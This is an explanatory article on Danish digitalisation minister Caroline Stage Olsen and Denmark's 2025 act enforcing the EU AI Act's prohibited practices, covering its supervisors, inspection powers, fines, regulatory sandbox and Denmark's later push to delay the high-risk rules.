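# Caroline Stage Olsen and Denmark's national implementation of the EU AI Act

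## Denmark's early law and the minister who proposed it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state, but each state has to decide who enforces it and how to punish those who break it. Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, made some of these decisions on 8 May 2025, when it passed a short statute, Act No. 467 of 14 May 2025 (the 2025 Act). Caroline Stage Olsen, the minister for digitalisation, had introduced the bill in February. The 2025 Act took effect on 2 August 2025, the EU's deadline. It covers only the uses of AI that the EU bans outright and the basic roles of the authorities. Stage Olsen left the rest, including supervision of high-risk systems, to a second bill.

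Stage Olsen, born in 1990, belongs to the Moderates, the party of Lars Løkke Rasmussen. She sat on Copenhagen's city council for the liberal party Venstre from 2014 to 2020 and worked in government affairs at British American Tobacco from 2016 to 2023. She had been Løkke Rasmussen's special adviser for about a month when she became minister on 29 August 2024. She did not win a seat in the Folketing until March 2026, and she remained minister until 3 June 2026.

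### Why a directly applicable regulation needs national law

An EU regulation applies directly in each member state without a national statute, and states generally may not keep other national legislation on the same subject. The AI Act still leaves some tasks to national parliaments and governments. Under Articles 28 and 70, each state must name at least one notifying authority, which appoints and monitors the organisations allowed to certify high-risk AI systems. Article 70 also requires at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply and acts when they do not, and a single contact point for the public and other countries. States had to name the authorities by 2 August 2025. Under Article 99, each state sets its own penalties.

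Denmark needed a new law to enforce the AI Act. Its general act on product surveillance, which made the national safety authority, Sikkerhedsstyrelsen, the default inspector, does not extend to products under the AI Act, according to the digital ministry's draft bill (Digitaliseringsministeriet, *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning*, 2024). Until the Folketing legislated, no Danish authority was responsible for enforcing the new rules.

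The rules themselves vary with risk. Article 5 bans certain practices altogether, among them some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. High-risk systems, for example some that employers use in hiring or banks in credit scoring, are legal under strict requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI, and the AI Act asks little of the rest. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. The original timetable, which Vinther (2025), in *Implementering af AI-forordningen*, presented for the Agency for Digital Government, ran in stages:

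| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to ensure AI skills among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; national authorities; penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

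The EU's Digital Omnibus for AI has since given companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules. Danish Standards reported its final approval in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

### The consultation

Before Stage Olsen took office, the government had already picked the Agency for Digital Government, a body under the ministry, as its lead supervisor. In May 2024 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party (SF), asked how the agency could meet Article 70's requirement of independence. The reply, in Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* (2024), was that only a few provisions of the AI Act require the degree of independence found in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The same objection came up again in the autumn.

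Stage Olsen's ministry sent its draft law out for consultation on 1 November 2024 and took comments until 29 November. Sixteen organisations and authorities responded. The consultation memo, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen* (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024), records their main points and the ministry's replies.

The most visible change came from the courts. The November draft named two market surveillance authorities, the Agency for Digital Government and the Data Protection Agency. The Court Administration, which runs the Danish courts, objected that an outside administrative body supervising the courts' use of AI would breach the separation of powers in section 3 of the constitution. The ministry agreed to add the Court Administration as a third authority, for the courts' administrative use of AI. Each court makes its own decisions about AI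 used in its judicial work.

More respondents complained that they could not tell who would supervise what. The Association of Danish Law Firms, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, the Confederation of Danish Industry and the Institute for Human Rights all raised this, as did the Data Protection Agency, which did not know which parts of the AI Act it was to enforce. The Data Protection Agency also objected to a rule that would have made it negotiate with the Agency for Digital Government before issuing regulations, although the two were supposed to be equals. In response, the ministry listed the prohibitions each agency would enforce and moved most rule-making powers to ministry level. It declined to add coordination rules to the law because it considered cooperation and clear guidance sufficient.

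Digitaliseringsministeriet changed its position much less on independence. The Data Ethics Council, a Danish advisory body, wanted the Data Protection Agency to do all the supervising. The law firms' association wanted the Agency for Digital Government to have the same organisational independence as the Data Protection Agency. The ministry answered that the AI Act expects supervision to follow sectors and requires only functional independence, meaning that the government may not instruct the authorities in individual cases or steer their priorities. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. The Council worried about indirect pressure on staff who report to the ministry on other matters, and a ban on instructions does little to prevent that.

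Section 3 of the November draft required the authorities to work in full independence, neither seeking nor taking instructions from the government. The signed act, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), omits that requirement. Its section 3 keeps only the rule that nobody can appeal a decision to another administrative authority. Article 70 still binds Denmark to the independence requirement, and the ministry explained how it interprets that requirement in the bill's explanatory notes.

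Business groups objected most strongly to a provision in the draft that let the authorities enter business premises without a court order. The Confederation of Danish Industry argued that section 72 of the constitution required an order first, and the Chamber of Commerce considered the power disproportionate. The ministry kept the power but expanded its justification, adding that an authority would normally ask for information before carrying out an inspection. It also narrowed the separate duty to provide information, which no longer covers people who are merely affected by an AI system.

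The bar on administrative appeals also drew protests from the IT industry association, the insurers and the Data Ethics Council, which said the courts were slow and had little technical expertise. The ministry replied that appeals to a higher authority would undermine the supervisors' independence, and that decisions could still be challenged in the ordinary courts.

The trade union confederation FH complained instead that the prohibitions, including the one on emotion recognition at work, would apply from 2 February 2025, but Denmark would have no authority to enforce them and no fines until August. The ministry answered that the AI Act sets both dates and that cases could go to court in the meantime. This is legally correct, but it meant that enforcement depended on private lawsuits for six months.

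The draft contained a clause allowing the minister to appoint the authorities for high-risk systems herself, with the agreement of the other ministers concerned. The Danish Regions, which run the hospitals, found it unclear how this clause fitted with the rest of the draft. Finance Denmark, the banks' association, asked why the draft left out the financial regulator, which had already announced that it expected a role. The ministry dropped the clause and promised to deal with high-risk supervision in the next bill. This made the law's purpose clearer and gave parliament the decision, but it also delayed the appointments until a second law could be passed, and that bill lapsed with the election of March 2026.

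### Through parliament

Stage Olsen introduced the bill, L 154, on 26 February 2025. Stage Olsen (2025) wrote in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* that its purpose was to create a framework for Danish supervision of prohibited AI systems, in step with the AI Act's staged application. She said she planned further legislation for the next parliamentary year to carry out the remaining parts of the Act, including supervision of high-risk systems.

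The first reading followed on 13 March. The day before, Dina Raabjerg of the Conservatives had asked in a written question, published by Folketinget (2025), why the bill included inspections without a court order when several respondents called this stricter than the EU rules required. It was one of five questions the digitalisation committee put to the minister, none of which changed the substance of the bill. The committee's report of 30 April, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen* (2025), contains two amendments, both linguistic and both from Stage Olsen. One replaces the word for "inspection" with that for "inspection visit", and the other inserts the word "for".

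The committee recommended adoption, and no party dissented. Parties holding 170 of the Folketing's 179 seats had members on the committee, from the Red-Green Alliance on the left to the Danish People's Party on the right. Four parties with one seat each had no member and therefore no say in the report. The second reading took place on 6 May. The third was the first item on Folketinget's agenda (2025) for 8 May, and the bill passed that day. King Frederik X and Stage Olsen signed the act on 14 May. It does not apply in the Faroe Islands or Greenland.

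The many objections raised in the consultation never became a conflict between parties. The bill's narrow scope probably helped, since the Folketing only had to decide how to enforce bans that already applied and was not yet considering the costlier rules for high-risk systems.

### Was Denmark first?

Trade publications such as PPC Land, which covers digital marketing, have claimed that Denmark was the first EU country to pass national legislation for the AI Act. Stage Olsen does not make this claim in her written introduction of the bill. Five weeks before the final vote, she answered a question in the Folketing from Bech-Nielsen, who had asked whether other member states were placing supervision in a government agency. In that answer, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* (2025), dated 1 April and signed by the minister, the Agency for Digital Government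 reported that most countries planned to use existing authorities. As far as it knew, only Malta had taken a final decision on its market surveillance authorities.

The case that Malta acted before Denmark is weak. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, compared all 27 member states as of late July 2025 and found that two Maltese bodies described themselves as AI Act authorities on their websites, but no formal designation was public.

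Lithuania, which the agency's answer left out, is the better candidate. Its parliament adopted amendments on 14 January 2025, almost four months before the Danish vote. They named the country's Innovation Agency as notifying authority and its Communications Regulatory Authority as market surveillance authority and contact point, according to the Ministry of the Economy and Innovation's *Artificial intelligence*. Many of the new provisions were due to take effect on 1 April, according to the ministry's *Seimas approves amendments to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence in Lithuania* (2025). On that timetable, Lithuania was also ahead on entry into force.

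Denmark was one of the first EU countries to legislate for the AI Act. It seems to have been the first to pass a separate act for it and the second, after Lithuania, to name its authorities by law. Lithuania named its authorities in two existing laws, on technology and innovation and on information society services. A survey of 18 EU countries by Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, found that only Denmark and Italy had a national AI law in place, and Italy's came later, in September 2025.

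The law was still early by a wide margin. By Pinto's count, only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the deadline. A week before the deadline, 21 governments had not yet put a bill to parliament. Finland's government had, but its parliament did not approve the legislation until 12 December 2025 (Eduskunta, *Punkt i protokollet PR 128/2025 rd*, 2025).

Some of the delay elsewhere came from elections and slow legislatures, and some from disputes over which authority should get which powers. France reportedly spent months on this and ended up with a scheme of 17 market surveillance authorities. Denmark named three existing bodies to supervise only the prohibited practices and put off choosing supervisors for each sector. Lithuania had postponed much the same problem. Even after its amendments, its Ministry of the Economy and Innovation described the division of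 work between the communications regulator and the sector authorities as the main remaining challenge.

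## How the 2025 Act divides supervision and punishes breaches

The 2025 Act has only thirteen sections, which name three supervisors, give them powers and set penalties for breaking seven of the eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. Much of the detail is in the explanatory notes to the bill, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025). Danish courts use such notes to interpret statutes, and several safeguards for companies appear only in the notes.

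### Who supervises which ban

Section 2 divides the bans by their letters in Article 5(1).

| Letter | What the AI Act bans | Supervisor in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people, even without their noticing, in ways that cause harm | Agency for Digital Government |
| (b) | Harmfully exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Agency for Digital Government |
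| (c) | Social scoring that leads to certain kinds of harmful or unfavourable treatment | Agency for Digital Government |
| (d) | Predicting from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime | Data Protection Agency, in part |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Agency for Digital Government |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Agency for Digital Government |
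| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Data Protection Agency, in part |
| (h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | None, because the ban does not apply in Denmark |

The Court Administration supervises the courts' administrative use of AI. Anyone who disagrees with a court's own decision about AI in its judicial work has four weeks to appeal to a higher court.

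The Agency for Digital Government is also Denmark's single contact point and its notifying authority. As notifying authority, it can set rules for organisations that want to certify high-risk systems. For example, it could require them to have accreditation from DANAK, the Danish accreditation body.

The bans apply to particular uses of AI, so a system that is banned for one use may be legal for another. Each ban has several conditions, and a case must meet all of them, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), the main guide from the Agency for Digital Government. The bans cover AI systems such as ChatGPT but not the underlying models, such as GPT-5. Software that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system. The guide's example is a case-handling program that fills in templates on an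 employee's instruction. The bans do not apply to military or national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, or people's private, non-professional use of AI.

### Can an agency under a minister be independent?

The Agency for Digital Government belongs to a ministry. In May 2024, Bech-Nielsen asked in parliamentary question 178 how that fitted with Article 70. Marie Bjerre, Stage Olsen's predecessor, answered on 6 June.

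Bjerre (2024) argued in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024* that Article 70 of the AI Act requires the same independence as the EU's market surveillance regulation. Both laws follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety rules. Article 74(8), on the supervision of certain high-risk systems, is one of the few provisions that require the stricter independence of a data protection authority.

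According to the bill's notes, functional independence means that the government cannot instruct the supervisors on their work under the AI Act, but can on their other tasks. The Agency for Digital Government was to place its AI Act supervision in an office that already carried out independent supervision under other EU laws. Digitaliseringsministeriet acknowledged in the consultation that the GDPR goes further, since it requires a data protection authority to choose its own staff and have sole control over them.

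Bjerre's reading fits the text of the AI Act, but the comparison with product safety is imperfect. Inspectors of ordinary products seldom have to investigate a project that their own ministry wants to succeed, but AI inspectors easily could. The Danish state, municipalities and regions aim to use AI across the public sector to free up at least 50 million working hours by 2035, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a Danish chapter by the law firm Bird & Bird. In the consultation, the Institute for Human Rights objected that the agency would remain subordinate to the ministry, whatever the rules said about instructions. The objection concerns a risk rather than any known interference.

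### Powers to investigate and intervene

Section 5 lets the supervisors demand all the information they need from those who develop, sell, import or professionally use AI systems. This includes information to determine whether a case falls within their jurisdiction. An authority can ask for technical documents, data, access to software or details of the supply chain. The IT industry association feared that the words "all information" would lead to excessive demands, but the ministry replied that the clause covers only necessary information.

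Companies whose systems are legal may also have to answer an authority's questions, since the authority often cannot tell whether a ban applies without asking. According to the notes, the total administrative cost to business will be no more than DKK 4 million (about EUR 540,000).

The right not to incriminate oneself limits an authority's power to demand information. If the authority has a concrete suspicion that the information would reveal a criminal offence by the person who holds it, the authority cannot demand it and must leave the matter to the police.

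Section 6 allows the supervisors to enter business premises at any time, with identification but without a court order. They can examine an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts, and the police can use force if a company refuses them entry. The notes add several restrictions:

- The authority must first try to get the information under section 5, unless that would defeat the purpose.
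- It must judge in each case that a visit is necessary and proportionate, and it must document the visit.
- It may arrive unannounced only if evidence might otherwise disappear.
- An outside expert may not be a competitor of the company, and a member of the authority's staff must accompany the expert.

The notes also mention that companies can complain about a visit, but not to whom. With administrative appeals ruled out, that leaves the courts.

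The ministry's main argument for allowing inspections without a court order is that applying for one takes time and resources, and that a company could use advance warning to remove evidence. The market surveillance regulation also requires states to allow unannounced inspections. But a judge could approve a visit without telling the company beforehand. The ministry also calls a court order a mere formality because access is necessary for effective supervision. This argument is weaker, because a judge is asked so that somebody other than the inspector decides whether a particular visit is necessary.

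Section 7 lets the supervisors publish their decisions on prohibited practices, including the name of the company or person. They must weigh the public interest against the damage in each case and leave out trade secrets. The notes expressly rule out systematic publication. This limits how much the decisions can guide others, although the Data Ethics Council and Akademikerne, the confederation of graduate unions, had hoped for such guidance.

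Under section 8, a supervisory authority can order anyone covered by the rules to comply with the bans. It can also suspend the supply or marketing of a system while it investigates. The Act allows this if the system "could pose a risk", but the notes limit it to systems the authority thinks may fall under letters (a) to (g), and exclude minor formal faults. The suspension may last only as long as the investigation requires.

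### Fines as criminal penalties

The AI Act provides for administrative fines, which authorities in many countries can impose themselves. Article 99(9) lets a country have its courts impose them instead, depending on its legal system, and Denmark does this. Section 10 of the 2025 Act makes breaches criminal offences punishable by a fine, so the three supervisors cannot fine a company, though they can investigate it and order it to stop.

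The Act sets out five groups of offences: breaking one of the bans in letters (a) to (g), giving the authorities false or misleading information, withholding information or blocking entry, obstructing a technical examination, and ignoring an order or temporary ban. Both companies and individuals can be liable. The authorities have five years to pursue a breach, instead of the usual two for offences punishable only by a fine, because the ministry expected large, complex cases.

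Under section 11, the minister for digitalisation can, after negotiating with the justice minister, make rules that let a supervisor offer to settle a case with a fixed-penalty notice, which would be quicker than going to court. The offender would have to plead guilty and agree to pay a set fine by a deadline. If the offender refused, the supervisor would report the case to the police with its own assessment of the right fine, and the courts would decide.

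Such notices are for simple, uniform cases with no doubt about the evidence or the size of the fine. Digitaliseringsministeriet explained in the consultation that section 11 did not yet allow any notices, because the rules were new and there was no case law. The Confederation of Danish Industry wanted the section removed. The Chamber of Commerce wanted the courts involved in every case where an authority recommended a fine. The first cases, at least, have to go through the police and the courts, as the Chamber wanted.

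### From complaint to fine: an example

If a company uses software that analyses the voices of its call-centre staff and reports when they sound angry or sad, an employee could complain to the Agency for Digital Government. In its guide, the agency invites complaints about suspected breaches in Denmark and says the AI Act's formal right to complain applies from 2 August 2026.

The agency first has to check that letter (f) covers the software. The ban applies only to software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. *Forbudt brug af AI*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's short guide for employers and schools, counts joy, sadness and embarrassment as emotions, but not tiredness or pain, so a system that only detects drowsy drivers would fall outside the ban. The ban also has an exception for medical and safety purposes, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion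 recognition systems in workplaces* reported from the European Commission's guidelines. Neither of these limits on the ban helps the call centre if it uses the software to manage performance.

Next, the agency asks the company for documentation under section 5. If the complaint already gives the agency enough evidence to suspect a crime, it may have to hand the case to the police at this point. Otherwise it can visit the company and test the software. The notes give a nearly identical example, in which inspectors might examine datasets and algorithms to find out whether a system recognises emotions.

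If letter (f) applies, the agency can order the company to stop. Such an order is more certain to apply than a temporary ban, because temporary bans under section 8 are directed at making a system available, and the call centre only uses one. Disobeying the order would be a separate offence.

The agency also has to consider the software's supplier. An employer is normally responsible for how it uses a system, but the supplier may share that responsibility if it sold the software for reading employees' emotions or could reasonably have foreseen that customers would misuse it in this way.

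The agency then reports the company to the police, and a court decides on the fine. The 2025 Act sets no amounts, so the maximum fines come from Article 99 of the AI Act. For a prohibited practice, the maximum is EUR 35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For misleading information, it is EUR 7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

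| Offence | Large firm, turnover EUR 1 billion | Small or medium-sized firm, turnover EUR 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | EUR 70 million | EUR 1.4 million |
| Misleading information | EUR 10 million | EUR 200,000 |

For prohibited practices, the fixed and turnover-based maximum fines are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. A large company with a lower turnover still faces a maximum fine of EUR 35 million.

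The court has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the company gained from it, and whether the company reported it. Until Danish courts have decided some cases, the ceilings are a poor guide to what the call centre would pay.

### Where the bans and fines do not reach

Because of Denmark's justice opt-out, letter (h) of Article 5, on live biometric identification by law enforcement, does not apply in Denmark, and neither do the conditions in Article 5(2) to (6). The AI Act therefore does not stop the Danish police from using live facial recognition in public, although other laws may. The November 2024 draft, published by Folketinget, included letter (h) in its rule on publishing decisions, but the bill left it out.

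Letters (d) and (g) apply only in part. Danish police and prosecutors may sort people by biometric data without breaching letter (g). The exemption from letter (d) is harder to interpret because the AI Act's definition of it is nearly circular. Under that definition, the ban does not bind Denmark to the extent that it applies to the use of the systems it covers. The opt-out concerns the state's own policing and criminal justice work, so a private company that profiles people to predict crime should still fall under the ban. The Ministry of Justice, not the Data Protection Agency, assesses which systems the opt-out covers.

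Public bodies are also hard to fine. Under section 27 of the Danish Criminal Code, state authorities and municipalities are criminally liable only for activities comparable to those of a private business. A municipality that used social scoring to decide who received benefits would be exercising public authority, so a court could not fine it, although individual officials could be liable. The agency could still order the municipality to stop, but fines would be weakest against the public authorities whose use of social scoring could do the most harm.

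A court also cannot fine a company under the 2025 Act for a banned practice that it stopped between February and August 2025, the six months before penalties applied.

### Enforcement since August 2025

When Stage Olsen introduced the bill, she listed the authorities' powers to demand information, inspect, publish selected decisions, issue temporary bans and seek fines. She did not say which prohibitions they should check first or how often they should inspect. Under the ministry's account of the authorities' functional independence, she could not make those choices.

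Most of the visible work since then has been guidance. In October 2025 the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) published its main guide, along with a separate guide for each of the five bans it supervises. One of these, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager en ikkemålrettet indsamling af ansigtsbilleder*, explains that a database can fall under letter (e) even if facial recognition is not its only purpose. The main guide described practical experience as very limited and said that examples would be added as cases arose.

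The Data Protection Agency's priorities for 2026 include AI in care and devices that monitor patients at home, according to GRIP's *Danish DPA releases new supervisory priorities 2026* (2026). These priorities appear to concern personal data more than the two AI Act bans the agency supervises.

No decision or fine under the 2025 Act appears to be public. The Chambers overview of regulators and guidance, updated on 21 May 2026, mentions none. The authorities may still have acted, since they need not publish their decisions and a company may stop a banned practice once an inspector contacts it. Without public decisions, nobody outside the authorities can judge how strictly they apply the bans.

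Staffing is equally hard to judge because the bill's notes mention spending on salaries, IT, training and travel but give no amounts or number of employees. They attribute the cost to the AI Act and conclude that the bill would have no significant economic consequences for the public sector. Two of the three supervisors had objected in the consultation. The Data Protection Agency asked the government to reconsider its estimate, and the Court Administration warned that it could not do the work within its existing budget. The ministry added a sentence acknowledging their expenses but did not give a figure.

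The EU's Digital Omnibus extends the bans to AI systems used to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate content without consent, according to *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026), a briefing by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão.

The version of the 2025 Act in force on 14 July 2026 still referred only to letters (a) to (g). Unless the new ban falls within one of those letters, the Act assigns no authority to supervise it and sets no fine for breaking it. The Folketing would have to amend the Act to change that.

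## Support for businesses and the call to simplify and delay the rules

The Agency for Digital Government and the Data Protection Agency also help companies follow the rules they enforce. Their main offer is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which officials guide a few selected organisations that are developing AI systems. The agencies set it up in autumn 2023 and opened it to applicants in March 2024, almost six months before Stage Olsen became minister.

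### The regulatory sandbox

Companies, public authorities and other organisations can apply to the regulatory sandbox, and participation is free. The agencies ask how much a project would matter to society, how new it is and whether the applicant has the money to finish it. Datatilsynet and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's application form, *Ansøgningsskema til den regulatoriske sandkasse*, also requires applicants to be, or be about to become, the provider of the system. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. This rules out the many firms that only buy AI from others.

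The first round drew 23 applications, and the agencies chose two, as DKNyt's *To AI-projekter er udvalgt til sandkasseforløb* reported. One project, from the municipalities of Copenhagen, Aarhus and Aalborg and the software company Systematic, would let care workers dictate their notes instead of typing them. The guidance in this round covered only data protection.

The second round added questions about the AI Act. Eleven companies, four public authorities and three associations applied by the deadline of 4 April 2025, and the agencies again chose two projects. Børns Vilkår, a children's charity, was building simulated conversations in which professionals could practise difficult talks with children. BrainCapture, a start-up, makes equipment that records the brain's electrical signals (EEG) so that specialists elsewhere can diagnose disorders such as epilepsy. It wanted an AI system to sort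 the recordings into normal and abnormal.

BrainCapture had four meetings with the agencies. The final report, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Automatiserede fortolkninger af EEG-signaler* (2026), works through the AI Act in five steps: whether the Act covers the product, whether an exemption applies, the product's risk category, the company's role and the requirements that follow. The agencies concluded that BrainCapture would be a provider and that the Act would not apply to its system until it went on the market. Whether the system would be high-risk depended mainly on whether it became part of a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The agencies also warned that a hospital patient's consent to the use of recordings would rarely count as voluntary.

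BrainCapture learned which facts would decide its obligations, but it did not get a final answer because the product was still at an early stage. The agencies also stated that their guidance did not certify the system.

The sandbox accepted four projects from 41 applications, so it can help most companies only through its published reports. According to Chambers, the first round's reports are not binding. A third round opened for applications at the end of March 2026.

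Stage Olsen inherited the sandbox and the plan to extend it to the AI Act, and the extension took place while she was minister. In April 2024 Bjerre, then the minister, told the Folketing's finance committee that the sandbox would start with data protection and cover the AI Act later. Bjerre said the government had set aside DKK 17 million (about EUR 2.3 million) for 2024 to 2027, split equally between the two subjects (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024).

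Companies outside the sandbox have to rely on written guidance. The Agency for Digital Government has published guides to the prohibited practices, advice on the AI Act's duty to ensure that staff have AI skills, and a guide for businesses on using generative AI safely. Stage Olsen can take only limited credit for the guides to the prohibited practices, because the supervisors write their guidance independently.

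### What the 2025 Act costs businesses

According to the bill's notes, published in the state's legal database, Retsinformation, the Danish Business Authority's unit for better regulation judged that answering the supervisors' requests for information would cost no more than DKK 4 million. Above that limit, the government's economic committee has to consider a bill's costs. Because the unit expected the cost to stay within it, the ministry made no closer estimate. The assessment also leaves out the cost of complying with the AI Act itself, which the ministry attributed to the EU.

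The ministry also had to check the bill against five principles for EU rules that affect businesses. A government led by Løkke Rasmussen introduced them in November 2015 to stop Denmark from adding to EU requirements without good reason, as the Danish Government's *Fem principper skal sikre ny EU-regulering ikke overimplementeres* (2015) explains. A later paper for Europaudvalget, the Folketing's European affairs committee, lists them:

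1. National rules should not normally go beyond the EU minimum.
2. They should not burden Danish companies more than comparable EU countries are expected to burden theirs.
3. Denmark should use the flexibility and exemptions that EU law offers.
4. Where possible, it should use alternatives to regulation.
5. Burdensome rules should take effect as late as possible.

The ministry declared that the bill did not conflict with any of them. The starting date supports this. Although Denmark passed the law early, the law did not apply until 2 August 2025, the last day the AI Act allowed.

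The ministry introduced the supervisors' powers a year early, modelling them on the minimum powers that the authorities would need under the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It had a practical reason to do so, since supervisors who could not demand information or inspect a system would have struggled to enforce the bans.

### From simplification to a pause

In July 2025 Denmark took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate EU laws. For six months Danish ministers chaired the Council's meetings and looked for compromises, including on digital legislation.

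That month Stage Olsen told Euronews that there were "no sacred cows" in the EU's digital rules and that all 27 member states should look for ways to simplify them. She wanted the European Commission's planned simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, to cover the AI Act. In *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, Kroet reports that she mentioned rules that were easier to interpret and fewer reporting demands. She did not call for a delay in the published interview, although the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, had just asked for a two-year pause.

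American officials and technology companies had also criticised the AI Act. Stage Olsen denied that their criticism was the reason for her position and said that Europe should simplify its rules for its own sake. She did accept an indirect connection, because Europe had to keep up with the United States.

Her ministry, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, commented on the Commission's planned strategy for the use of AI in *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, written between late April and early October 2025. It argued that the EU should postpone the requirements if the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. The ministry called this "stop the clock", the phrase that supporters of a pause were using in Brussels.

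As president of the Council, Denmark then confirmed in a discussion note of 23 September that the standards were late and asked the other governments whether this could justify a pause. The member states were divided, as Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported.

On 10 October Stage Olsen told Agence Europe that companies did not have the right standards and guidelines, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" She blamed the lawmakers for not being ready and described a regulatory pause as central to reducing the burden on industry. Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported the idea, but that the Commission showed little interest.

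Four days later the Danish Government (2025) sent the Commission its formal proposals, which asked for the high-risk deadlines to be delayed by "at least a year". MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025) described this simply as a one-year pause. The government wrote that the standards would be at least a year late, and that the original timetable had assumed companies would have time to adapt once the standards were available.

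The state of the standards supports this argument. In July 2026, less than a month before most high-risk rules were originally due to apply, the standard for quality management had passed its final vote but was not yet published. The standards for risk management and cybersecurity were still out for consultation, and those for bias and data quality had not yet reached consultation, according to Danish Standards. But Stage Olsen overstated it when she said that companies could not comply. Standards help a company meet the requirements and prove that it has done so, but the AI Act allows other ways to do both. Without the standards, compliance would have been more expensive and less certain, especially for small firms.

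### Proposals that went beyond a delay

The government's paper also contained permanent changes to the AI Act, which received less attention:

- Small and medium-sized firms would hand over technical documentation for high-risk systems only when an authority asked for it.
- They would also get an exemption from some of the most expensive duties, quality management and monitoring after sale.
- Companies would no longer have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Public bodies that protect those rights would monitor them instead.
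- Companies would not have to report every breach of EU fundamental rights law as a "serious incident".
- The duty to ensure AI skills among staff would become a recommendation.
- The EU would abolish the duty to register high-risk systems in a public database, or limit it to essential information.

Late standards are a reason to postpone these duties but not to remove them, so the government needed other arguments for removal. On staff skills, it argued that companies did not know what level was sufficient and spent too much for fear of breaking the rule. However, Denmark's own agency had published guidance on the subject.

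The argument for small firms is weaker. The government reasoned that their systems posed less risk because they were unlikely to spread as widely as those of large providers. This may be true on average, but a start-up with a few employees can sell a recruitment tool to hundreds of employers, and the company's size makes no difference to the job applicants the tool rejects.

The AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to consider the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. Under the Danish proposal, public bodies would check companies afterwards instead. The government considered this more efficient and reliable, since small firms often lack the expertise to judge such effects. It would work only if the public bodies had enough staff to find problems that the companies had not looked for.

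### An early law and a call for delay

Denmark's early law and its request for a pause concerned different parts of the AI Act. The 2025 law enforces the bans, while the government asked the EU to pause only the requirements for high-risk systems. It is consistent to enforce a ban on social scoring while asking for more time before employers and banks have to document their AI systems.

Lithuania, the other country to legislate early, also supported a pause, so the call for delay did not come only from governments that had fallen behind.

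In early October 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, published a report on its round table with campaigners, regulators and several governments. The report described the debate about a pause as a "vicious circle", because member states might put off appointing their authorities while they waited to see whether the deadlines would move. The warning applied to Denmark too, which had named supervisors for the bans but not yet for high-risk systems.

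Some governments at the round table wanted to suspend the high-risk requirements, but said any pause should be limited and targeted rather than open-ended. The Danish proposal partly met that condition. It covered only the high-risk rules, and the government argued that an extra year would keep "constructive pressure" on the standards bodies. But the government asked for a delay of "at least a year", with no upper limit. In her published remarks to Agence Europe, Stage Olsen did not address the risk that governments would delay appointing authorities.

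A delay also disadvantages people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants and borrowers, because they have to wait longer for the AI Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. In the meantime, Danish law still forbids employers to use recruitment software that discriminates on unlawful grounds, and data protection law applies whenever a system processes personal data. However, these laws do not require the provider to show that a system meets the AI Act's standards before selling it.

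### What the EU adopted

The Commission changed its position within weeks. On 19 November 2025 it proposed in the Digital Omnibus that the high-risk rules should start once standards and other support tools were available, according to the announcement reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. Denmark had put the delay on the Council's agenda, but its presidency ended six weeks after the proposal, and Cyprus held the presidency when the Council adopted the final law.

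The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved them on 29 June. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

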